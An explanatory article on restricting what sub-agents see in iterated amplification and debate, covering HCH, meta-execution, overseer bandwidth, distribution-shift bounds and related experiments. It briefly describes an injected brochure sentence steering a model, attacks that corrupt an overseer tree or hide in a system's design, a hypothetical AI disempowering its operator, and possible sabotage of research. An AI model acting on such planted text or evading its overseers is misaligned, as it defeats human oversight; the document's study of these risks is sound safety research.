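# Restricting information flow among sub-agents in iterated amplification and debate

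## Amplification, debate and what each agent is kept from knowing

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed iterated amplification in a series of blog posts from about 2016. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Both schemes split a question among many copies of an agent, and the designer has to decide how much each copy can see. Any rule that limits this is an information restriction, known in the early discussion as "knowledge isolation".

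### Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check

A common way to train a model is to have people rate its answers and adjust it towards the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI systems from exceeding human ability. Supervision gets harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, especially at machine scale and speed. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny even though it knows, in a broad sense of the word, that they are incorrect. If raters reward such answers, training will make the system give more of them. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore use AI to help humans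 with oversight. They call this amplified oversight, and iterated amplification and debate are early versions of it.

Suppose a village council has a forty-page brochure for a solar pump and a survey of its well, and wants to know whether its village of 400 people should buy the pump. The answer depends on three smaller questions. How many litres of water do 400 people need in a day? How many litres a day would the pump lift from a well 60 metres deep? Can a mechanic nearby get spare parts?

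One person could settle all this in an afternoon. But suppose the council member in charge has only ten minutes, and a model has just given her a confident yes. She can't tell whether the answer is right. Alignment researchers worry about similar questions that one person couldn't settle in any amount of time.

### One round of amplification

The council member is the overseer, the person whose decisions the training process treats as the standard. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. In the pump case, H writes three subqueries and sends each to a separate copy of M, which acts as a sub-agent. The copies answer that the need is 20,000 litres, that the supply is 24,000 litres, and that repairs can be done within a week. Since supply exceeds need and repairs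 are possible, H answers "buy it". Through this process, called amplification, H and the three copies together answer a question that H could not have handled in her ten minutes and that M might have got wrong in a single attempt.

The amplified system is slow because every question takes some of H's time and three calls to the model. So the trainers collect many questions and the amplified system's answers, then train a new model to produce those answers directly, a step called distillation. Given the pump question, the new model should output "buy it" at once, without subqueries or a human.

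Then the loop starts again with the new model in place of M. H can now delegate questions as large as whether a village should buy a pump, so she can use them as subqueries when answering a larger question, such as how the district should spend its water budget.

In symbols, each round trains M(n+1) to match Amp(M(n)). Suppose that H works without a model in the first round, that she always asks three subqueries after that, and that distillation loses nothing. M(1) then reproduces H working alone, M(2) reproduces H with three helpers who each work as H would, and M(n) stands in for 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(n−1) human contributions, or (3^n − 1)/2. That comes to 4 after two rounds, 13 after three and 29,524 after ten. H never does more than write three subqueries and read three answers. The scheme is appealing mostly because the work that a human has to do and vouch for stays the same size as the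 question grows.

Distillation loses some ability in practice. Chi (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, describes a system of ability X that rises to X + a through amplification and falls back to X + a − d when a faster model learns from it. The loop makes progress only while a is larger than d. Chi also gives the best-known precedent, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It searches through possible continuations to find better moves than its network would pick by itself (amplification), and the network then learns to pick those moves without the search (distillation). The rules of Go determine who won, whereas in the pump case the only standard is H's judgement of the pieces that reach her.

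In the version above, the new model imitates the amplified answers, but other forms of distillation are possible. In comments that Chi printed alongside the text, Christiano said he preferred one in which the model learns to maximise the overseer's approval. He also wrote that the iteration should run in parallel with ordinary training, so the separate rounds are a simplification. H does not have to be a person every time. Hubinger notes that M can play the part of H for some fraction of the questions, more often when it is confident.

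### HCH, the limit of the loop

If the rounds went on for ever, the model would eventually stop changing under amplification, so M would equal Amp(M). Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an idealised tree in which the council member asks three copies of herself, each of those copies may ask further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could build it, and Hubinger points out that imitation would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time.

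HCH is still useful to argue about because it separates worries about the tree of humans from worries about training. If the tree itself would give bad or dangerous answers, perfect training would only reproduce them. Hubinger argues that HCH's safety depends on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow. The hope is that, since the tree contains only humans whose behaviour the designers can prescribe, all the pressure towards one answer or another comes from those humans. The alternative he mentions is memetic selection, where an idea takes over the tree because people tend to pass it on. HCH's ability depends entirely on whether humans can always break tasks they cannot do into easier ones, which is an open question.

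In Chi's description, a copy in the tree can pass on another copy's insight by including a pointer to it in a message instead of repeating it in full. Christiano's meta-execution takes this much further, with agents that handle large objects through pointers and never read them whole.

### Debate in outline

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers to the same question, and a judge less capable than either decides who wins. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

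Suppose one debater argues for buying the pump and claims it will deliver 24,000 litres a day. The other replies that this figure is for a well 30 metres deep, that the village's well is 60 metres deep, and that the table on page 7 of the brochure gives 14,000 litres at that depth. The judge, our council member again, reads only that row of the table. She doesn't have to work out how much water the village needs, because both debaters accept that it needs 20,000 litres, and she can decide without hearing about spare parts.

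Amplification collects an answer to each of the three subqueries, while a debate can go straight to the one in dispute. Debate's designers hope that a false claim will usually have a weak spot, that a capable opponent will find it, and that the judge will recognise it once it is pointed out. If a plausible falsehood tends to beat an honest rebuttal instead, training rewards debaters for arguing falsehoods.

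### Five restrictions

The definition of Amp(M) doesn't limit what information H and the copies of M can share. H could paste the brochure, the survey and the council's question into all three messages, let the copies confer, and keep a transcript for later questions about pumps. A designer can therefore split up a question without restricting information. In what follows, an agent that sends a subquery is the parent, the agents that answer its subqueries are its children, and children of the same parent are siblings.

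A designer can withhold the parent's full question from the child. The copy that estimates water use then receives only "How many litres a day do 400 people need?" and is not told about the pump, the brochure or the council. If the council's question also mentioned 200 cattle and H left them out of the subquery, the copy cannot notice the omission.

A parent can also be restricted to seeing only short answers from its sub-agents. H reads "24,000 litres" but does not see the table that the figure came from, or the line under it about the depth of the well.

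Siblings may have no contact with each other. Suppose the copy studying the pump's output discovers that the motor wears out quickly under heavy load. This would be useful to the copy looking into spare parts, but that copy can learn it only if the first includes it in its answer and H then passes it on in a new subquery.

Each call may also start without memory of earlier calls. Last week a copy of the same model found an error in another brochure from this manufacturer. Today's copy has no record of that error, so it reads the new brochure without extra scrutiny.

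The remaining restriction is in debate, where a judge sees only part of an argument. In the example, she reads one row of one table and the two statements that led her to it, but not the rest of the forty pages or the other points the debaters might have raised.

A designer can impose some of these rules without the others, for example by capping the length of answers while letting siblings communicate, or by erasing every copy's memory while showing each one the whole question. When all the rules for children apply, a copy's only information about the current task is the text of its subquery.

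### Corrigible agents and attacks

An agent is corrigible if it is disposed to help its operators, be honest with them and accept correction. Hubinger describes a corrigible system as one that tolerates, or even assists in, corrections, safeguards and improvements. Because corrigibility is a disposition, a corrigible agent can still be wrong. A copy that reports 24,000 litres when the truth is 14,000 may be corrigible, provided the mistake is honest and the copy would help the council find it.

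Being corrigible also differs from having the right values. Chi quotes Christiano's example of an AI that effectively pursues his long-term values, given some indirect definition of them. It would probably disempower him in the short term to expand faster and keep him safer. Christiano calls such a system aligned but not corrigible. Chi adds that corrigibility is still a fuzzy concept with no clear formal definition, which is awkward for a scheme that relies on it so heavily.

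An attack is an input that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, whether or not anyone designed it to. For example, the pump's manufacturer might print a sentence in the brochure telling any model that reads it to recommend the purchase, and a copy might obey. A badly scanned table, unlike anything in the training data, would count too if it made a copy argue for the pump when its job was to report a number. A sufficiently manipulative passage could also make the council member herself stop cooperating.

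### What the isolation is supposed to buy

In *Prize for probable problems* (spring 2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He listed several obstacles that he thought might defeat it. Important parts of cognition might be too big to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to decompose safely. Corrigibility might be incoherent or too hard to learn, or amplification might fail to preserve it. Most of the prize went to doubts about what small, isolated agents can learn or withstand. Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post and discussion on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces, and the commenter Eric Langlois received $3,000 for arguing that combining agents may protect them from attacks less well than one might think.

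One commenter in the thread asked why the scheme isolates its agents, a question that won nothing. The commenter had complained that the scheme looked brittle, since one misunderstanding anywhere in the hierarchy could spoil the result. Another participant suggested giving the same problem to several subordinates in different ways, then taking a majority vote or treating disagreement as a warning. The commenter liked this but still could not see what the isolation was for. The commenter granted that isolation is useful in machine learning, for instance in cross-validation, which tests a model on data kept out of its training, but thought a framework that could pool or isolate knowledge as needed seemed better. In the commenter's example, Alice in Department A of a company can get a message to Bob in Department B only through her boss, then the chief executive, then the head of Department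 B, and the commenter asked what this "game of telephone" was "buying us".

The reply, a reader's interpretation of Christiano's blog posts, named two benefits of isolation. It keeps the queries a distilled model receives in use similar to those it was trained on. It also keeps each agent's possible inputs few and small enough that people can search them for attacks beforehand, which gives some confidence that no input will corrupt an agent. The reader was still unsure whether a system built this way would be capable enough.

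## How a question is answered when no agent sees all of it

Agents that read only short messages are little help with a large question unless they can work on material that none of them has read in full. Christiano's meta-execution uses pointers to make this possible. Suppose the village council wants to find the lowest of 1,024 dealers' quotes for a pump. If the council member had to paste the quotes into her subqueries, she would have to handle the whole list herself. With a pointer to the list, she can pass it on without reading it.

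### Messages and the four operations

A message consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. In "Which is the lowest quote in #1?", the reader sees the mark "#1" but not the list it stands for. The message a pointer refers to can contain more pointers, so a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size.

An agent starts out seeing a single message. From there it can do four things:

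- Look at a message by following a pointer. It sees the text, while any pointers in that text stay closed.
- Create an agent. It gets a pointer to a new agent that has seen nothing yet.
- Send a message to an agent and see the reply. The message may include pointers, which the recipient can open.
- Reply to whoever asked the question, which ends its own work.

Christiano wrote the code *alba* to make the proposal precise. It lets a person play the agent by typing commands such as *view*, *ask* and *reply*. *Ask* creates an agent and sends it a question. *Reflect* gives an agent a pointer to itself that it can include in its messages. Christiano described the system as theoretical and listed several of its problems as deal-breakers. The code has stand-ins for the powerful AI it would need.

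### The lowest of 1,024 quotes

Suppose that every message in the list either divides its quotes into two halves or points to a single quote. The search then begins as follows. (In the code, a pointer can have a different number for each agent. Here the numbers stay the same throughout.)

| Step | What the active agent sees | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A receives the question | "Which is the lowest quote in #1?" | Any of the quotes, or how many there are |
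| A looks at #1 | "The quotes in #2, followed by the quotes in #3" | What is in either half |
| A creates agent B and asks it about #2 | B sees "Which is the lowest quote in #2?" | B cannot see A's question, or that there is another half |
| B replies | A sees "#4" | The price behind #4, or how B found it |
| A creates agent C and asks it about #3, and C replies | A sees "#5" | The price behind #5, or how C found it |
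| A creates agent D and asks "Is #4 lower than #5?", and D looks at both | D sees the question, "7,450" and "6,980" | The list, and what the numbers stand for |
| D replies, and A ends by replying "#5" | A sees "No" | Either price |

B and C handle their halves the same way A handled the whole list. After ten halvings, each list is down to a single quote, and the agent given that list replies with a pointer to the quote. No agent reads more than two prices, and A reads none, even though it gives the answer for all 1,024.

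Pointers alone don't stop an agent from reading a lot. B could open them until it had seen all 512 quotes in its half, though it has no pointer to the other half. To keep an agent's view small, the designer needs a separate limit on what it may open. The designer can also loosen the isolation. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by a research organisation that tried out such schemes with people, proposes a *reflect* command that returns a pointer to the entire tree of questions and answers. If that tree included the questions further up, an agent unsure whether to answer in dollars or euros could ask a sub-agent to find out which the original question called for, without reading that question itself.

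### Budgets

Christiano also describes a version with a computational budget. The first agent gets, say, 10^9 operations. Looking at a message uses one operation, and so does sending one. An agent that sends a question must give the recipient part of its budget, and the recipient can return whatever it doesn't use. An agent that runs out must reply at once, but it can reply with an error message in which it asks for more operations and explains why it ran over.

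In the quote search, each of the 1,023 splits takes four operations (one look and three messages), each of the 1,023 comparisons takes two looks, and each of the 1,024 single quotes takes one look. The total is 4,092 + 2,046 + 1,024 = 7,162 operations, far below 10^9. But A can't work this out because it doesn't know how long the list is. It can give B almost half of its budget, take back what is left and do the same with C. If the list were very lopsided, B might run out even though C needed almost nothing, and A would have to ask again with a larger budget.

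### Why nothing ever changes

Agents and messages are immutable. When A sends D a question, the original D doesn't change, and A gets back a pointer to a new version that remembers the exchange. In the code, a message to agent @7 brings a reply from agent @8, so a follow-up such as "By how much?" should go to @8. If A wants a second opinion uninfluenced by the first answer, it can send "Is #5 lower than #4?" to @7, which has no memory of the comparison.

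Messages work the same way. A request to sort the list returns a pointer to a new list, and #1 still points to the old one. Because existing messages don't change, an agent only has to work out what reply would be accurate and helpful to whoever asked. If B could reorder the list while C was reading it, B would need to know what every other agent expected of that list, and the designers would have to build those expectations into the agents from the start. Christiano saw no comparably simple way of doing this.

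People change, and nobody can store a copy of a worker's mind to question later, so Ought would use the written workspace as a substitute. A different worker reads what the first one saw and wrote, then handles the next message. Anything the first worker had in mind but didn't write down is lost. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes two constraints used in its trials with people. Users had time budgets they could pass on to subquestions, and each workspace had a limit on the number of characters going in and out. Both were meant to push participants to break the work into small units.

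### Hiding the question as well

In the search above, A still reads the council's question. Meta-execution puts that question behind a pointer too. The first agent receives a generic question, roughly "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?", where #2 points to the council's question. If the agent opens #2, it might find only "the question that starts with word #3 and continues with words #4". If it then opens #3, it might find the word's first letter and a pointer to the remaining letters.

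Christiano calls this a level of indirection. It confused at least one careful reader, Donovan, who asked what it adds to a tree of agents that already uses pointers. He guessed that the tree and the pointers mainly make the system more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it harder to attack. Ought's account fits his guess about the indirection. If M(H) is a procedure in which a human H chooses every move, then meta-execution is M(M(H)), because a whole tree of humans chooses each move that a single H would have made. If reading some message in full would make H malfunction, the tree may be able to analyse the message piece by piece.

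The final answer can also be a tree that no agent has read in full, so it has to be turned into an action. In Christiano's scheme, a program does this by asking for the first character of the output, then for the rest of the string, and repeating. It can work out each character's numerical code by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is odd. One way to continue is to ask the same about half the number, rounded down, until the number reaches zero. The "b" in "buy" has the code 98, so it takes 15 questions this way. If the reply to a yes/no question is neither "yes" nor "no", the program asks again.

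### Parsing a sentence

Anyone could write a program to find the lowest price. In an online discussion of meta-execution, a participant asked Christiano for a worked example on language and supplied a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still". Christiano's sketch starts with an agent that holds a pointer to the list of words. For every way of splitting the list in two, the agent asks for the most plausible meanings of each part and how plausible they are. It then asks, for each pair of meanings, what the two could mean together.

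The agent that combines them works with descriptions such as "a noun phrase that refers to #1" and "a verb phrase which implies that its subject satisfies #2", so it doesn't need the words themselves. Other agents judge how plausible a reading is by considering its consequences, other ways the speaker could have put it, or how common a construction is in a large database.

Christiano conceded that working out the whole tree would be exponentially slow. A sentence of n words can be cut in n − 1 places, and if the agents start from scratch on every part, they have to interpret 3^(n−1) phrases. For 20 words that is about 1.16 billion, more than the budget of 10^9 operations. Yet the sentence contains only 210 different stretches of consecutive words. Because the answer for each stretch stays the same, the system can save and reuse it, which Ought calls caching.

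### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

None of these rules limits the length of a message, so a pointer could lead to a single letter or to forty pages. William Saunders, who took part in the online discussions of Christiano's proposals, argued in 2018 that Christiano's writing contained two different pictures of the overseer, though he said this was his own reading and could be mistaken.

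Under high-bandwidth oversight, the overseer has between 15 minutes and a day. She reads as much of the input as she can in that time, can look at the results of tasks she delegates, and accepts any request in ordinary language. The main requirement is that she tries to be helpful. The hard part is breaking tasks down competently. Saunders asked whether people who don't understand a maths textbook could together solve a problem from it if each had only 15 minutes with the book.

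Under low-bandwidth oversight, the overseer may read the question she receives and the answers to her subqueries only if they belong to a finite set of allowed inputs. She has to pass anything else on to other copies of herself without reading it. This is meant to keep out attacks, because one copy that reads a corrupting argument could spread it to the rest.

### The overseer as a lookup table

Saunders pointed out that a table can replace the person if the set of inputs is finite. Someone shows her every input once and records what she does, and the system uses the record from then on.

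In the quote search, a table for agent A needs only seven entries, one for each situation A can be in: it has seen only the question, found two halves, found a single quote, received the first pointer, received the second pointer, received "yes" from D, or received "no" from D. The same seven entries work for any list because A never learns a price. D needs a much larger table. If prices have up to four digits, D might see any of 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 pairs. At 30 seconds an entry, 400 people working 40 hours a week could fill in that table in a year. For longer prices, D could delegate the comparison digit by digit, and a table for two digits has only 100 entries.

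So if an amplified lookup table could not do some task, no number of copies of a low-bandwidth overseer could do it either. The argument also covers the high-bandwidth overseer, because only finitely many texts are short enough for a person to read in a day. But no one could write out her table, since a screen of just 500 letters and spaces has about 10^715 possible states. The low-bandwidth overseer's table might be small enough to write out and check.

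Ought notes that delegation combined with pointers is computationally universal, so an amplified table can in principle compute anything a computer can. Each agent can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, while seeing only one cell of its tape. It is harder to know whether people can put what they know into such small entries. A translator who can't explain how she translates, for example, may not be able to.

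In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes something very close to Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer. He writes of an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and of a "giant lookup table" of human responses to simple questions. He accepts that a group of such overseers would fail at some problems that one person can solve, but leaves open whether enough of them could become arbitrarily smart in other respects or would get stuck. If they could, their simple questions would form what he calls a core for reasoning. If amplification works well at all, he thought it about equally likely to use an explicit core that people understand or a messy core learned from humans.

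### How much fits into one input

The range Saunders used for the size of the set, 10^8 to 10^30, also comes from Christiano. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 randomly drawn queries would not contain an attack, felt unsafe with numbers like 10^30, and did not know where in between attacks would appear. Saunders turned these numbers into limits on what an overseer may read.

If each unit of an input has b possible values, an input of n units can take b^n forms. If at most S possible inputs are allowed, the longest input is therefore log S / log b units, rounded down.

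| Kind of input | Possible values per unit | Units at 10^8 | Units at 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels with 4 bits each | 16 | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | About 6 | 10 | 38 |

These match Saunders's figures except for the letters, where he gave an upper end of 20. His figures for typical English are the most generous, because they leave only about six likely choices for each word, or 2.6 bits. Another reasonable estimate is one bit per letter and five letters per word, which would shrink the range to between 5 and about 20 words. "How many litres a day do 400 people need?" has nine words, so at 10^8 it would fit at 2.6 bits per word but not at five.

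### What Saunders concluded, and the replies

Saunders thought Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version most likely to work, and this made him more nervous about the whole approach. A high-bandwidth overseer could handle some hard problems as they come up, for instance by reading a summary of a difficult decision and using her judgement. For a low-bandwidth overseer, people would have to work out beforehand how to reason about such problems in tiny explicit steps. The AI would then learn from that explicit reasoning, and less from how people actually think. He warned against finding the scheme plausible by picturing the high-bandwidth version while also counting Christiano's optimism about the low-bandwidth one. He still saw value in high-bandwidth experiments, because if that version fails, the low-bandwidth version will fail too, and if it succeeds, people might be able to break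 its subtasks down further.

One commenter found the contrast between explicit and human-like reasoning messy. The commenter argued that even 15-minute tasks would need a lot of explicit reasoning, and that people already solve maths problems in explicit steps without becoming less human. The commenter thought the scheme would have serious problems if explicit reasoning by a group with an enormous budget couldn't match longer intuitive reasoning by one person. Someone who replied agreed that this is a matter of degree, but said that intuitions about what a large group of people can do apply less and less as the bandwidth falls. The first commenter later expected the tasks to be "absolutely tiny" and to need a huge amount of structure around them.

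Another commenter asked whether meta-execution was a form of low-bandwidth oversight (60% likely, in the commenter's estimate), a general method (30%) or a form of high-bandwidth oversight (10%). The answer was that it is a general method, most useful at low bandwidth. An overseer who can read a whole chapter of a maths textbook might still need it, because reading one chapter doesn't let her solve complicated problems in the subject.

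Another proposal was to combine the two, using a high-bandwidth system to design the core for reasoning, or even to oversee a low-bandwidth system, in case unaided humans are not smart enough to do either. Others asked how this would help with security. One answer was that the high-bandwidth system would run for less time and receive fewer inputs, and that people might be able to check an overseer they could not have designed. But if an attack had already corrupted the high-bandwidth system, that system could hide the same attack in its design and corrupt the people checking it. The proposal might still work if a smaller system could avoid such attacks and still produce a good overseer. For example, a tree of 10^20 agents might be likely to encounter one, while a tree of 10^15 agents might not.

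## How small queries keep training close to deployment

People write the first training examples for iterated amplification under ordinary working conditions. A council member reads a question and perhaps a page of a brochure, thinks for a few minutes and writes an answer. A model trained on thousands of such examples will usually do well on similar queries, but nobody knows in advance what it will do on very different ones. A difference between the queries in training and the queries in use is called a distribution shift, and isolation is meant to keep it small.

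After ten rounds of amplification, the tree behind one answer represents 29,524 human contributions. If each comes with 200 words of notes and every agent passes on everything it has received, the top agent receives about 5.9 million words. No person read that much to produce a training example. The content also gets stranger, because later agents work on harder questions and read notes that models wrote for other models, in situations no council member was ever in.

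Suppose that every agent sees only a short message. A district asks whether it should replace its village pumps with a pipeline from a desalination plant, and no training question mentioned desalination. The first agent asks what the pipeline and the pumps would each cost over 20 years and how often each would break down. Further down the tree, agents receive queries such as "How many litres a day do 9,000 people need?" and "Is 310,000 lower than 280,000?", which look much like queries that people answered in training. The district's question is new mainly in how its parts fit together, and each agent has to deal with only a small part of that structure.

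The agents that split up questions also need inputs like those they saw in training, but the first agent in this example reads about desalination. Meta-execution avoids this problem by always giving its first agent the same generic question, with a pointer to the real one.

### A bound on the failure rate

Let p(q) be the probability that a training query is q, d(q) the probability that a deployment query is q, and f(q) the probability that the model fails on q. Let M be the largest value of d(q)/p(q) for any query. Since d(q) is never more than M × p(q),

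deployment failure rate = Σ d(q) f(q) ≤ M × Σ p(q) f(q) = M × training failure rate.

If the model fails on one training query in a million and M is 100, it fails on at most one deployment query in 10,000. The worst case occurs when every failure falls on queries that are 100 times as common in deployment as in training. The bound requires a good estimate of the training failure rate, but no assumptions about how the model works inside or how well it generalises. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would have to see about three million queries without a failure.

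A factor of 100 in the failure rate matters because a tree makes many calls. The search through 1,024 quotes used 3,070 agents. If each agent independently fails on one in a million queries, at least one fails in 0.3% of searches. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, that rises to 26% of searches.

The bound gives no guarantee if some deployment query had no chance of appearing in training. Suppose that one deployment query in 1,000 is of a kind that training never included. Then p(q) is zero for these queries and M is infinite. The model could fail on all of them, giving a deployment failure rate of one in 1,000, even if it made no mistakes in training.

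Short queries help because small differences between training and deployment multiply with length. As a crude illustration, suppose a text consists of independent words, some of which are 1.3 times as common in deployment as in training. For a nine-word query, M is then 1.3^9, or about 11. For a brochure of 16,000 words, it is about 10^1823. Real words aren't independent, so the second number means little, but it illustrates why bounding M for whole brochures is impractical.

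Designers can also limit M directly by drawing some training queries from the deployment distribution. If 1% of the training queries come from it, then p(q) is at least 0.01 × d(q) for every query, and M can't exceed 100. To do this, designers only have to know what the deployment queries will be.

### Five toy tasks from 2018

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes training a network, X, by iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks. A short hand-written program, H, took the place of the human. H could send subquestions to X, and it could also ask "primitive questions" about single facts, such as whether two points in a graph are linked, and get the correct answer immediately. A second network learned to imitate H, so training rarely required calling H itself. X then trained on the answers that it and the imitator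 had produced together.

| Task | Typical question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k rounds of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Half the rounds, then the same number again, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions? | Look up x := f(y, z), then ask for y and z | 6,000 |
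| Union find | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | Ask for a point between x and the labelled point, then ask for the label from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all six-digit binary strings that match 0\*\*1\*0 add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

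X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. That network needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task.

Christiano and colleagues chose the training questions so that every subquestion was also reasonably likely to be one of them. For the shuffles, they picked the number of binary digits in k, from two to six with equal probability, and then picked the digits after the leading 1 at random. H turns a question about k = 13 into two about k = 6, and each of those into two about k = 3, which it can answer with primitive questions alone. Each halving removes one binary digit, so every chain ends at k = 2 or k = 3. These two values make up 20% of the training questions, compared with 3% if the researchers had picked k evenly from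 2 to 63.

In this task, questions with three to six digits lead to subquestions with two to five digits. Each of these four lengths makes up a quarter of the subquestions H asks directly but only a fifth of the training questions, so no value of k is more than 1.25 times as common among those subquestions as in training.

Nobody could calculate such a figure for the council's questions. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a realistic project might start with the questions people care about, and its designers would then have to construct a distribution that also covers all the subquestions. Their experiments also didn't test short inputs for the trained model, X, because X received the whole network or list of definitions. Only H and its imitator were limited to small parts of each problem. The results do support the claim that the loop can learn from its own subquestions when the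 training questions cover them.

### Does every level have to recognise unfamiliar queries?

One commenter in the discussion of Christiano's prize imagined a chain of model versions in which each version answers what it can and passes anything unfamiliar to the version before it, until the question reaches the human. A version that is too cautious passes down too many questions and overloads the people at the bottom. The commenter counted it as a safety failure if even one version was too confident and answered a question it should have passed down.

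Suppose each of 20 levels independently misses 1% of the queries it should have passed on. The chance of at least one miss is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With 100 levels, it would be about 63%. To keep the total chance low for any number of levels, the miss rates have to shrink quickly from one level to the next. For example, rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%.

The commenter did not see how to train a detector that good. Version 5 would have to recognise the unfamiliar questions that version 15 will send it, and nobody can collect those before version 15 exists.

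Christiano replied that amplification has a dynamic like this, but that it mainly works by having an agent break the question into simpler pieces, not by handing it to a weaker, more robust agent. After enough steps, an unfamiliar query should have become a set of familiar subtasks, so on this account there is no row of 20 detectors. But if each split has a 1% chance of producing an unfamiliar subquery or leaving out something important, a path through 20 splits still has an 18% chance of going wrong somewhere.

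Christiano accepted that the distribution shifts as amplification goes on, and that the designers need a guarantee on a distribution they can't yet sample from. He called this "clearly pretty hard", but it looked significantly easier to him than the full problem, partly because only some failures matter. An agent can guess wrongly about what people want as long as it keeps treating its guess as provisional and does nothing that would be irreversibly bad if the guess is wrong. He was optimistic that a smarter agent could recognise the really bad failures and that a model could learn never to make them, though he also wrote that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

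He disliked the commenter's term for the task, "anomaly detection", because a catastrophic failure can happen without any change in where the queries come from. The ratio bound doesn't rule out such failures either. Even if deployment matches training exactly, so that M is 1, a model that fails catastrophically on one in a million training queries will fail at the same rate in deployment.

### Training that continues during deployment

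If designers can't sample the deployment queries beforehand, they can train on them as they arrive. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano argues that this is enough in low-stakes situations, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the queries change, the system may do badly until it adapts, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

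He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. Over T decisions, the system should lose no more than about ρk√T compared with an aligned one, or ρk/√T per decision (leaving out a constant factor). Suppose a model answers 100 pump questions a day and its developers retrain it every night, so k is about 100. After 10,000 answers, the allowed loss per answer is still ρ, the same as if every answer caused the largest possible loss. It falls to a tenth of ρ after a million answers and a hundredth after a hundred million.

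The total loss is the sum of the small losses from each decision, each calculated on the assumption that the system behaves well from then on. A known theorem bounds this sum if the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, but Christiano expected a similar bound to hold for them on heuristic grounds, and said he would revise this view if experiments contradicted it.

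Two conditions limit how far retraining can replace small queries. First, the product ρk, the damage the models can do before retraining catches up, must be small compared with everything at stake. It isn't small if a model can corrupt its own training process or quickly take control of resources from people. Second, the training signal must be right about the new queries. Christiano warned that a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps could still deteriorate step by step if people can't understand any of the steps. Retraining on a new kind of question helps only if someone can tell good answers from bad ones, and amplification and debate are meant to make that possible.

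*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, relies on continuing to train the system while it is in use, which is called online training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Debate has to make the system mostly honest during training, and online training then has to keep it honest as the work changes. The argument also requires a setting that can tolerate some errors, much as Christiano's does.

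### Splitting long inputs in current models

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether splitting an input keeps each call to a large language model within the range the model handles well, mostly to improve performance rather than safety. A language model can process only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) at once, and its answers tend to get worse long before the input reaches that limit.

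Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, had a model work on a prompt without reading it in full. Their system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and shows the model the prompt's length, its opening and how to access the rest. The model then writes code that cuts the prompt into slices and sends each slice, with a question, to a fresh model call. The answers are stored in other variables, and the first model sees only a shortened version of what its code prints. The variables serve as pointers do in meta-execution, although no rule keeps the slices small.

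Two of their tests use inputs well within the models' limits. In OOLONG, a model must classify nearly every line of a 131,000-token text by meaning and then count. In OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token text. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Coder is an open model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passed its subqueries to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

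| Model and test | Reads the prompt directly | Code, no sub-calls | One level of sub-calls | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 failed on OOLONG-Pairs even though the inputs filled less than half of its 272,000-token limit. Code alone accounts for much of the improvement on that benchmark. On OOLONG, code without sub-calls lowered GPT-5's score, and the gain came entirely from sending slices of the input to other calls, even though a smaller model answered them. This roughly fits the distribution argument, since a short slice is closer to what a model handles well.

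Qwen3-Coder mostly did worse with two or three levels of sub-calls than with one. Zhang and colleagues traced this to syntax errors. The model often wrote faulty code, and with more levels its sub-calls did too. Splitting a task is itself something a model can be bad at.

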